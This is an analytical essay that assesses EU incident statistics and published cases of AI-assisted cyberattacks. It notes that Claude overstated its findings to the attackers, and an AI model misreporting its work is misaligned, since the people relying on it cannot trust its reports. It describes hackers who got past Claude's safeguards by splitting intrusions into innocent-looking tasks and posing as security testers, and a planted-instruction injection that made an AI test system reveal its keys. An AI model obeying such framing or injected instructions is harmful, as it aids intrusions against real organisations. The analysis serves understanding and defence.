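If AI is making attacks cheaper and faster, there should eventually be more of them. ENISA tries to count incidents across the EU in its annual *Threat Landscape*. The September 2026 edition covers 8,257 incidents from 2025, while the previous one covered 4,875 from July 2024 to June 2025. The total rose by 69%, but ENISA changed what it counts between the two editions. Its method also does not require analysts to record whether attackers used AI.

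### How ENISA collects its data

ENISA has published these reviews since 2013. Under the method that ENISA (2025) set out that August, analysts look for reports of incidents every day. Most of their material is public: security companies' reports, social media posts and the "leak sites" where ransomware gangs name their victims. Member states and private partners add anonymised information.

The analysts grade each source from A to F for reliability and each piece of information from 1 to 6 for credibility. They also rate how much the event matters to the EU, and use these ratings to decide which reports to process. For each incident, they try to answer nine questions, including which sectors it affected, how the attackers worked and what they wanted. None of the nine is about AI. An analyst could record the use of AI under the attackers' methods, but only if a victim or investigator had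 noticed and reported it.

Incident counts overrepresent attackers who want publicity. Activists announce their DDoS attacks and ransomware gangs name their victims, but spies keep quiet. Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) write in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* that reports of espionage typically appear six months to more than four years after the event. Much of the spying in 2025 is therefore missing from that year's figures. The figures may also include some older spying, because ENISA sometimes counts earlier incidents that came to light during the period.

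Small companies are probably also under-represented. Gangs mainly use leak sites to pressure victims who haven't paid, so a firm that pays quickly may never appear on one. This gap is serious because cheaper attacks should reach small firms first.

A threat may not have grown even when reports of it have increased. Boutemeur and colleagues point out that the number of reports partly reflects what readers are interested in.

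### The figures for 2025

DDoS attacks made up 51.3% of the incidents in the 2026 edition. Another 39.5% were unauthorised access, the main category for break-ins. ENISA attributes 57.3% of all incidents to ideology, 29.3% to money and 5.9% to state-linked espionage.

The most common incidents were not the most harmful. ENISA wrote that the attacks claimed by ideological groups "did not result in large-scale or significant impact," as quoted in *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* (Hinton, 2026). Organisations in critical sectors told the agency they regard DDoS as "noise" and worry mostly about ransomware. A ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier affected about 200 municipalities and regional authorities, according to *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026).

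ENISA's summary also gives 77.8% for phishing and 60.4% for the exploitation of software flaws, which cannot be shares of the same total because they add up to 138%. The summary does not state the base of the phishing figure, but its wording suggests that phishing made up 77.8% of social engineering (attempts to trick people). If so, the figure does not show how often attackers used phishing rather than a software flaw.

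The 60.4% covers only the 5.2% of unauthorised access cases in which ENISA could identify how the attackers got in. Hinton calculates that this leaves about 170 of roughly 3,260 cases, of which about 103 involved a flaw. Since the method of entry is unknown in the other 3,090 cases, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 3% to 98%.

Hinton also suspects that the 170 cases are unrepresentative. An exploited flaw is easier for investigators to identify because it has a CVE number and a patch history, whereas a break-in with a stolen password can be hard to reconstruct. If so, the 60.4% figure overstates the role of software flaws, which are where ENISA is most worried about AI.

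ENISA writes that criminals, state-linked groups and the people behind disinformation campaigns all continued to integrate AI into their activities in 2025, but it gives no figure for this. In its press release *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, the agency adds that it expects attackers to make increasing use of emerging AI models. That forecast cannot be tested against the 2025 incidents.

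### Comparing the two editions

The most visible change between the editions is the fall in the share of DDoS attacks, from 76.7% to 51.3%. The fall looks different when those shares are applied to the totals.

| | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS share | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| DDoS attacks (calculated) | about 3,740 | about 4,240 |
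| All other incidents (calculated) | about 1,140 | about 4,020 |

The number of DDoS attacks went up by about 13%. Their share fell because the number of other incidents more than tripled.

According to Hinton, ENISA began tracking more kinds of cybercrime for the 2026 edition, including data breaches and fraud. This would have raised the total and lowered the DDoS share even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed, so the counts don't show that break-ins also tripled. The wider scope probably also explains much of the rise in the share of financially motivated incidents, from 13.4% to about 29%.

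ENISA also relabelled some of its categories. In the 2025 edition, "intrusion" made up 17.8% of incidents and "unauthorised access" only 0.4%. The 2026 edition puts most break-ins under unauthorised access, so comparing that category across the two editions would show a hundredfold increase. The editions also measure exploited flaws against different totals. The 2025 figure of 21.3% is a share of all the entry methods ENISA identified, including phishing, while the 2026 figure of 60.4% is a share of only the 170 or so cases of unauthorised access.

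The editions' periods also overlap in the first half of 2025. If ENISA counted those six months the same way both times, the 500 extra DDoS attacks are the difference between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and the increase between those half-years would be well above 13%.

ENISA used AI "in a limited capacity" to help collect and process the data for the 2026 edition. This may have helped its analysts find more incidents, which would be another reason the total could rise without a change in the number of attacks.

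The rankings in the two editions can still be compared. DDoS was the most common type of incident in both, ideology the most common motive and public administration the most frequent target. ENISA says its changes did not substantially affect the rankings. Hinton agrees, but notes that the shares changed a lot.

### Does 80% of phishing use AI?

According to the summary of the 2025 edition, AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of "observed social engineering activity worldwide" by early 2025. This figure does not come from ENISA's 4,875 incidents. If accurate, it would be strong evidence that criminals had adopted AI on a large scale.

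Later in the same edition, Boutemeur and colleagues make the narrower claim that over 80% of the phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 reportedly used AI "to some extent". They cite KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which gives a figure of 82.6%. KnowBe4 sells email security and staff training, and the report's data come from the company's own email filter, Defend, unless it states otherwise.

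KnowBe4 gives the 82.6% figure on a page of headline statistics, without explaining how it recognised AI. Recognising AI from an email alone is hard, because a person can write the same sentences as a model. A chapter on AI does not explain the method either. It covers "polymorphic" phishing, in which criminals send many emails that differ only in small details to get past filters. KnowBe4 found signs of AI in 90.9% of these emails in 2024, compared with 73.8% of all phishing emails.

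KnowBe4's examples of polymorphic emails include subject lines that end in random letters and numbers, which a few lines of ordinary code could produce. If KnowBe4 treated such variation as a sign of AI, its figures would be too high, but it is unclear whether it did.

ENISA's summary then extended the claim to social engineering worldwide, although the data covered only email received by one company's customers. Social engineering also includes phone calls, text messages and fake websites, which email filters don't check. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* repeated the broader version as the agency's claim. KnowBe4's blog post *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) in turn quoted the ENISA report on the growing role of AI. A reader who saw both could easily think that a public agency had independently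 confirmed the company's findings.

Even an accurate figure of 80% would show only how widely criminals had adopted AI. Suppose a gang that sends a million phishing emails a month starts using a chatbot to correct the grammar. The share of its emails that use AI would rise from zero to 100%, even if it sent no more emails and caught no more victims. KnowBe4 reports that phishing emails increased by 17.3% compared with the previous six months. That is a modest rise if AI is used in four fifths of them, and some of it could come from new customers or better detection.

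Boutemeur and colleagues use the phrase "industrialisation of phishing operations" to describe phishing-as-a-service, in which platforms copy a company's login page and send out the links for criminals with little skill. One of these platforms, Darcula, has imitated more than 200 organisations and reached victims in over 100 countries. Cloning web pages and filling in templates does not require a language model, although one could make the messages more convincing.

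### Faulty references in the 2025 edition

ENISA has since reissued the 2025 edition as version 1.2. The log at the end lists only edits to the references, in December 2025 and January 2026.

The likely reason is that researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found many broken links in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025, as described in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. *Der Spiegel* reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them, or about 5%, were wrong. That report is almost certainly the 2025 *Threat Landscape*, which came out in October and has 492 footnotes.

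Some of the broken links had probably never worked, rather than breaking when a website moved its pages. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and had "APT29" in its address, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. The researchers took such errors as strong signs that a language model had invented the links. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said a single click would have been enough to notice.

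ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". The revised version corrected some of the links, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it contains no AI-generated content and that all its references were accessible when it was published.

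ENISA drew the incident counts from its own dataset, so the faulty footnotes do not undermine them. The footnotes matter more for the chapter on AI, which consists mostly of findings from other organisations. The KnowBe4 report exists and contains the figure, but ENISA described it too broadly.

### Incidents at EU institutions

CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* (2026) covers the EU's own institutions and the suppliers, partners and sectors connected to them. CERT-EU monitors the institutions directly, so its data on them depends less on what attackers choose to announce. Espionage and preparation for later attacks make up 38% of recorded activity and cybercrime 30%, a very different mix from ENISA's. This is partly because CERT-EU gives priority to collecting information on espionage.

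Some of its counts rose sharply in 2025. It identified 174 groups or individuals behind malicious activity, up from 110 in 2024, and 198 targeted software products, also up from 110. But it warns that part of both increases comes from its own expanded use of automation and AI in monitoring.

Meanwhile, the number of significant incidents at the institutions fell from 15 to nine. CERT-EU does not know why and does not take the fall as a sign of fewer threats or better defences. That caution is justified, because such small numbers vary a lot by chance. If each of the 24 incidents had been equally likely to happen in either year, the yearly counts would differ by six or more about 30% of the time. Several of the nine also involved the same attacker, which makes chance differences even larger.

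Attackers got in through a software flaw in seven of the nine incidents, and two of those seven involved zero-days. Phishing was among the methods CERT-EU saw attackers try most often, but phishing emails rarely seemed to succeed. Software flaws are therefore the most damaging route into these institutions, and AI could plausibly make that route easier to use. Targeted phishing emails fell from 41% to 31% of attempted entry methods, while phishing by phone increased. Voice cloning may have contributed to the shift, but CERT-EU does not say how many of the calls used it.

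CERT-EU does describe attackers using AI, but one of its examples shows how hard this is to establish. In October 2025, a group linked to China sent phishing emails in five languages under various false identities. The evidence that it had "likely" used language models was the pace and variety of the emails and the incoherent decisions behind them. AI use would be much harder to detect if attackers checked the model's work.

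### Why the counts do not settle the question

Most incidents contain even less evidence of AI than those emails. In the gateway example, the device's records might show a login request with an overlong user name. That request would look the same whether an expert had spent a month on the exploit or a model had written it in an hour. ENISA's analysts work mainly from public reports, so they would know even less.

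DDoS attacks make any effect of AI harder to see, because they need no frontier model and follow political events. In public administration, where DDoS made up 81.8% of incidents, Pogorelec writes that attackers repeatedly timed their attacks to coincide with elections, police operations or events in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Some of these attacks fail. During the Eurovision Song Contest in May 2025, pro-Palestinian activists claimed to have attacked EU institutions' websites. CERT-EU saw traffic increase, but none of the sites went down.

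Even a large effect on break-ins could therefore be hard to detect in the total. Suppose that a fifth of the 3,260 cases of unauthorised access in 2025 began with a software flaw, and that AI then doubled the number that began this way. That would add about 650 incidents and raise the total by 8%. Between the last two editions, the number of incidents other than DDoS rose by about 2,900, and much of that rise was probably because ENISA had started counting more kinds of crime.

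The data also end in December 2025, too early to show what the strongest models can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos more than three months later, and criminals could not download a model of similar ability until almost a year after the data end. If ENISA keeps to its calendar, incidents from 2026 will appear in the autumn 2027 edition, and many espionage cases will appear later.

An incident count measures volume but not cost or speed, so it would not change if a gang used AI to carry out the same number of break-ins with half the staff.

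ENISA could make its figures more useful by reclassifying past incidents under the current categories and reporting break-ins separately from DDoS attacks. A breakdown of ransomware victims by company size would be especially informative, despite the gaps in leak-site data. If AI is making small firms worth attacking, their share of victims should grow, and the growth would be visible even if nobody could tell which attacks used AI.

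## Attacks in which AI use is documented

ENISA's analysts rarely find out whether an attacker used AI, but the companies that run the models sometimes do. Someone who uses Claude or Gemini to attack a network sends every instruction to the model through the developer's computers, where the developer's staff can examine the record. Most well-documented cases therefore come from Anthropic and Google. Both companies also sell AI for defence, and neither has the records of other developers' models.

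### A spying campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and banned the accounts.

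The hackers had built a system that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the hackers claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The hackers chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen passwords to move deeper into a network and which data to take.

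In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked on a flaw for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. Someone who spends ten minutes on every four hours of Claude's work could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once. That would save much skilled labour, but the estimate excludes the time needed to build the system and deal with Claude's mistakes. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results carefully.

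Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain exactly what it counted. If it counted actions, a person who gave one instruction for every nine actions by Claude would have done 10% of the work, even if that instruction decided the outcome. Anthropic also argues that a pace of several operations per second proves that the model was working autonomously. That pace rules out a person typing each command, but ordinary scripts can work that fast too. The conversations with Claude, which only Anthropic has, would be better evidence.

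Outsiders could verify little, because Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that would help other defenders recognise the group. AI CERTs, which offers AI certifications, mentions researchers who urged caution because there was so little independent validation. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

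That doubt was reasonable in 2025, but it is less convincing now that AISI has watched newer models take over simulated networks without human help. The tests make the campaign plausible but cannot confirm Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work AI did.

### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives outsiders more detail. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and for several of them it lists traces such as the attackers' internet addresses. According to an AP story carried by the radio station WDBO, it also includes snippets of the prompts and malicious code. The table shows four of the operations.

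| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Work done with AI | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | more than 20 | phishing, break-ins, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | email from at least eight organisations; more than 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | no total given | exploring networks, writing scripts, copying data | data from about 200 customers of one software supplier and thousands of customers of another |
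| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | about 50 | searching for flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance | student data from an education company; citizens' records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | no total given | reconnaissance, reviewing code, developing an exploit | break-ins at four or more websites; about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform |

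In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated attacks rather than just answering questions. People still set the targets and reviewed what to steal.

The Russian-speaking group spied mainly on Ukrainian and European governments and on makers of military drones. Anthropic says its findings fit earlier public reports about Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Previously, malware makers needed time to develop a replacement after each detection. Anthropic says that if agents can do this automatically, defenders gain much less from each detection, "at least in theory".

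In July, Microsoft had described the same method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, which the group used to reach people connected with Ukraine. This supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but the evidence for AI's role still comes from Anthropic. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic counted organisations targeted, including some that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance.

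The best evidence on speed comes from attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. In one case, they went from a single stolen access code to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Three hours is fast, but not unprecedented. In Unit 42's cases from 2025, the fastest quarter of intruders began stealing data within 72 minutes. The number of organisations that a few people could attack at once is more striking, but they reached many of them by breaking into suppliers, which doesn't require AI.

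Most of these intrusions began with stolen passwords or access codes, not software flaws. One of the criminals downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a standard scanning tool to search them for access codes that the developers had left inside by mistake. AI was more useful once the criminals were inside a network, because it could work out how an unfamiliar network was set up and write scripts for it. Anthropic says the criminals often did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

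The Chinese-speaking group best fits ENISA's concern about industrialised discovery. The group's AI agents examined the software of network devices around the clock, wrote exploits for suspected flaws and tested them on copies of the products. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Google's worldwide count of flaws both disclosed and exploited in 2026 averages about 18 a month. If most of the group's finds were real, a few people had built up an unusually large stock of exploits. Anthropic does not say how many of the possible zero-days the group confirmed or used against a victim.

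The French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The stolen campaign records included people's political opinions, which makes these attacks more serious than the DDoS attacks that activists usually carry out. The activist ran the whole month-long operation on stolen API keys, the codes that connect a paying customer's software to a model, so other people paid for the AI. Estimates of an attack's computing cost, such as AISI's $168 for a median run on its hardest network, are therefore too high for attackers who steal their access.

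The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, the Mythos and Fable families. Either the extra safeguards on those models worked or Anthropic missed some misuse, which it cannot rule out from its own records. The operations it did find did not depend on the kind of model that alarmed ENISA in the spring. Anthropic argues that AI's help with every stage of an attack is a greater danger than its ability to write exploits.

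### Google's evidence from code and break-ins

Google can also draw on Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, a source that most AI developers lack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a move towards the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, which is close to the Euronews headline. But it also says that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

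Its most important case is a zero-day exploit that criminals had apparently built with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, though they would still have needed a valid password for each. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and believes it may have stopped the attack in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the attack. No victims are known.

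Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, without having the criminals' conversations with a model. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Few criminals would bother to write these for themselves, so a model very probably wrote the code.

The evidence that AI also found the flaw is weaker. Google points out that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and older scanning tools tend to miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but an experienced person could also have found the flaw and then asked a chatbot to write the code. SiliconANGLE called this the "first confirmed case" of its kind, while Google claimed only "high confidence" that AI supported both finding the flaw and writing the code.

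This detection method also works only on careless attackers. Deleting the explanations and the invented score removes most of the evidence, and a model can do that in seconds.

The evidence is stronger for a case that Google published in September. Mandiant's investigators traced the theft of thousands of login credentials to a suspected criminal who had first broken into an organisation's cloud systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The attacker then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions for a group of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected the credentials, fixed technical problems as they arose and changed internet addresses to avoid being blocked. The campaign took less than six hours, including the time to build the system.

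The attacker had to break in and write the instructions, but had little to do after that. This comes close to industrialising one stage of an attack. The case does not show how long a skilled person with ordinary scripts would have taken. Criminals were harvesting passwords automatically long before they had AI agents, so the agent may mainly have saved the attacker the work of writing and repairing scripts.

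Google said it had not yet seen AI exploit a zero-day against a real target entirely on its own, according to Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google saw gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

### What Dutch military intelligence reported

An intelligence service can learn about an attack without help from an AI developer or a victim. MIVD's *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch military intelligence service, came out on 21 April. It says that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing and that Russian hackers can work at high speed, partly because they can automate part of their attacks, "including by means of artificial intelligence" (translation by the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media).

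The passage is cautiously worded, giving automation as only one reason for the speed and AI as only one way of automating. It cites no cases or figures, so readers cannot tell which stages AI carried out or how much faster it made them. United24 Media goes somewhat further in its own summary, writing that Russia is using AI "to intensify its cyberattacks on Europe".

MIVD may know more than it can publish. Its statement covers 2025, before the strongest models existed, and is useful mainly as support from a different kind of source. The service sells no AI products, but it has an interest in how seriously politicians take the threat. In the foreword, its director calls for changes to the law that sets its powers.

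The same chapter describes a Russian attempt to take over the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of officials and soldiers around the world. The hackers got into the accounts of several Dutch government employees. MIVD does not mention AI in its account of this campaign, so even a successful operation against many targets may not depend on it.

### A fraud with faked colleagues

Victims have confirmed losses from deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people's faces and voices. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering company Arup joined a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police made the case public, and Arup later confirmed that it was the victim.

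AI supplied the faces and voices, but the criminals still had to choose a suitable employee, invent a reason for the payments and arrange bank accounts to receive the money. The fraud also predates the other cases, so it did not require the models that worried ENISA in 2026.

Criminals can justify weeks of preparation for a gain of $25 million. The case proves that deepfakes can work against a large company, but it provides little evidence of whether they are cheap enough to use on thousands of small ones. A better sign of industrialisation would be many small losses from similar calls, with evidence that the same group had produced the voices automatically. ENISA's general warning about faked audio and video does not include an example of this.

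### Was the Binance theft an AI attack?

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Commentators linked the theft to AI before Binance had explained how it happened. The next day, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) presented it as a sign of a coming wave of AI hacking.

The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 November that security experts believed North Korean hackers used AI to research targets and deceive people. The headline states the AI use as fact. A group's general use of AI makes it more likely that AI played some part in this theft, but it doesn't show what AI did or whether the theft would have failed without it.

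Binance gave its own account on 3 November. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) reports that the hackers had spent months getting into Binance's systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and compromised internal AI tools. The company said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets. It also rebuilt systems and withdrew the access codes of the engineers concerned, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

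Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed the hack on employees' "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from plain-language instructions. In this account, the hackers turned Binance's own AI against it. Within a week, the headlines had shifted from the attackers' use of AI to Binance's.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the expert likewise pointed to Binance's own AI tools, which had become part of the hack. None of the steps Binance described required the hackers to have their own AI. People can conduct fake interviews and tamper with software without AI, and North Korea has plenty of skilled hackers. The hackers may have used AI to prepare the interviews, but Binance's account contains no evidence of it.

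The theft is also a poor example of industrialisation. The hackers spent months on one target, and with so much money at stake, they had little need to save on labour. If 50 people had worked on it for a year at $100,000 each, the total of $5 million would have been less than 0.1% of the amount stolen. AI could have halved that cost without affecting whether the theft was worth attempting.

Binance's experience does fit another pattern in the developers' reports, in which a company's own AI tools give attackers a new way in. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated test system would read. The system then revealed its access codes. The criminal tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. In this case, automation did help the attacker move quickly from one victim to the next.

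### Did AI help attack the supermarket freezers?

Euronews linked ENISA's November warning to a series of attacks on supermarkets. On 12 October, attackers took remote control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French shops and sharply raised the temperature, according to the AP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Cyberattacks Target Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Across Europe* (2026). French police reported large losses of food and, in some cases, fires. A second wave followed three weeks later (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*).

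Xinhua's *Refrigeration disruptions hit supermarkets across Europe amid cybersecurity concerns* (2026) reports that the second wave, on 2 November, affected 13 SuperValu shops in Ireland, dozens of Delhaize shops in Belgium and Luxembourg, and several chains in Sweden, where one shop found its fridges and freezers set to 50 degrees Celsius. Euronews' *ENISA alerte* (2026) reports that at least 12 European countries were affected in October and November, France worst of all.

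Xinhua's account does not mention AI and says the authorities had not established who was responsible for the second wave or whether the incidents were connected. *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, says nobody had claimed responsibility for either wave. It is usually hard to tell whether attackers used AI without knowing who they were. There was therefore no public evidence of a link to AI when these reports appeared, and coverage of ENISA's report a week later supplied none.

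The link between AI and the refrigeration attacks seems to come from how ENISA presented its report. Lepassaar cited both frontier AI and the attacks as reasons to share information faster. Both can be good reasons even if AI did not cause the attacks, but a reader who saw the AI headline above a story about hacked refrigeration systems could easily miss this.

The attacks could have reached as many shops without AI. SuperValu's owner said the problem was limited to one model of refrigeration equipment. CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* points to weaknesses in controllers connected to the internet. If hundreds of shops use the same controller and can all be reached online, an attacker who learns how to control one can industrialise the attack by repeating it on the rest with a simple script.

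AI might have made it easier to find a flaw in the controllers, or the attackers might have used a password that nobody had changed. To tell which, investigators would need to learn how they got in and, ideally, recover their tools or accounts. Records of their conversations with a model would settle whether they used AI. Code like that of Google's zero-day would be weaker but still useful evidence.

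### How common are such attacks?

The cases from Anthropic and Google leave little doubt that both spies and criminals have used AI to carry out large parts of real attacks. They are much less useful for estimating how often this happens. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" because it chose the most notable and novel ones, so they cannot show what an average criminal does with AI.

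Anthropic has also published an analysis of a larger group, the 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated checks and Anthropic's own investigators had identified these accounts. The figure includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the total would be about 1,660 if it caught half of them and more than 16,000 if it caught one in twenty. It is also not a count of attacks, since one hacker can open several accounts and some accounts may never have been used to break into anything.

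For the same reason, a rise in bans or published cases could mean either that misuse had grown or that detection had improved. The number of known cases could also fall while the use of AI in attacks was growing, because criminals who switch to an open-weight model on their own machines disappear from a developer's records. Mandiant can still find traces of such attacks, but only if the attackers leave some and the affected organisation asks it to investigate.

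Anthropic and Google have mixed interests in reporting these attacks. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing for Anthropic, which makes the basic facts more believable, but it is also good publicity for the product's abilities. In its 2025 report, Anthropic justifies continuing to release models that people can misuse in this way by saying that defenders need the same abilities. Both companies also reported something reassuring about their own products. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini for the zero-day, and Anthropic found no hacking with its newest models.

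Other security teams can partly check Anthropic's September report by searching their own records for the internet addresses it lists. A match would confirm that the attackers had been there, but not how much of the work Claude had done. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified", which is too sweeping for this report.

Anthropic writes that a year earlier, campaigns like those of the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates would have needed many skilled people. This is an informed judgement by investigators who saw the attackers at work, but it is the hardest claim to check because Anthropic had no similar group without AI to compare them with. Thefts through a supplier's systems and mass searches for leaked passwords were common before these tools existed. To measure AI's effect, researchers would need to know how many people took part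 in comparable attacks, and how long the attacks took, before and after the attackers adopted AI. Police who seize a gang's computers and messages may be able to find that out.

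## How ready defenders are and what the EU proposes

The harm from faster attacks depends partly on how long organisations take to patch. ENISA's figures on patching times come from a phone survey described in *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025). Between May and August 2025, interviewers questioned senior staff at 1,080 organisations across all 27 EU member states. All the organisations were in sectors that NIS2 treats as highly critical, and 83% were large.

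Zorz highlights three findings from ENISA's November 2026 report. Among companies that manage IT systems for others, 45% took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and 43% ran no security assessment in a year. Of all organisations, 37% named supply-chain risk as the hardest NIS2 requirement. All three percentages also appear in the 2025 survey, so they are more than a year old. They predate Claude Mythos and don't measure how defenders have responded to it.

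### How long patching takes

The survey found large differences between groups.

| | Over three months to apply critical patches | No security assessment in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| All organisations | 28% | 30% |
| Large organisations | 23% | 24% |
| Small and medium-sized organisations | 51% | 63% |
| IT service management providers | 45% | 43% |

Only about 110 IT service management providers took part, so the 45% represents roughly 50 companies. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 54%. But participation was voluntary, and respondents gave rough estimates. Some may have been reluctant to tell an EU agency how slow they were.

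The question was about the providers' own critical systems, not those they run for customers. Customers are still at risk, because an attacker who breaks into a provider may be able to use the provider's access to customers' networks. An attack can also cut customers off from services the provider hosts, as the ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier did.

There is no sign that patching has become faster. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56% of organisations took a month or more to patch. Philippou and colleagues put the 2025 figure at 63%, although the numbers in their chart add up to 60%. The samples differ too much for either increase to be meaningful.

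Among these organisations, AI could worsen the position of those that used to patch just in time the most, because the slowest were already exposed for long periods. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to exploit a new flaw and now need five. A company that patches after 21 days was exposed for one day and is now exposed for 16. A company that patches after 90 days was exposed for 70 days and is now exposed for 85, about a fifth longer.

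Figures on old, unpatched flaws can make defenders look worse than they are. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms. Between 86% and 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were at least 90 days old. But this count leaves out flaws the firms had already fixed. If a firm has 100 new flaws a month, fixes 95 the same day and never fixes the other five, after three years it will have 180 open flaws, 92% of them more than three months old. The Detectify data therefore show that some flaws stay open for a long time, but not that most do.

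The 37% figure for supply-chain risk also needs correcting. The questionnaire in *NIS Investments 2025 Survey data companion document* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) let respondents choose up to three areas as the most challenging, so 37% is the share who included supply-chain risk among their choices. It came third, behind patching at 50% and keeping the business running after a disruption at 49%. The mistake began with ENISA, which wrote in one place in its main survey report that 37% found supply-chain risk the most difficult requirement.

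### Why the national scores look better

ENISA also publishes an EU Cybersecurity Index, which scores each member state out of 100. The EU average in the 2026 edition is 71.53, according to Zorz. Of the 27 countries, 22 score between 60 and 80, two score higher and three score between 40 and 60.

The index tracks national policy and practice, while the survey asked individual organisations what they do. A country can have a good cybersecurity strategy, a capable incident response team and strict laws while many of its companies take four months to install a patch. Laws also take time to have an effect. Austria's main NIS2 provisions began to apply only on 1 October 2026, 1,354 days after the directive came into force, according to APA-OTS's *NISG 2026* (2026), a press release from the consultancy KPMG.

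The index and the survey overlap somewhat, since Philippou and colleagues say their data feed into the index. But a composite score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a country that scored 75 on 19 equally weighted indicators and only 5 on a twentieth, for patching, would score 71.5 overall, almost exactly the real EU average.

Comparing the 2026 index with the 2024 one would be misleading because ENISA changed the framework between the two editions. In the same example, replacing the patching indicator with one on which the country scores 75 would raise its overall score by 3.5 points, even if its defences hadn't changed.

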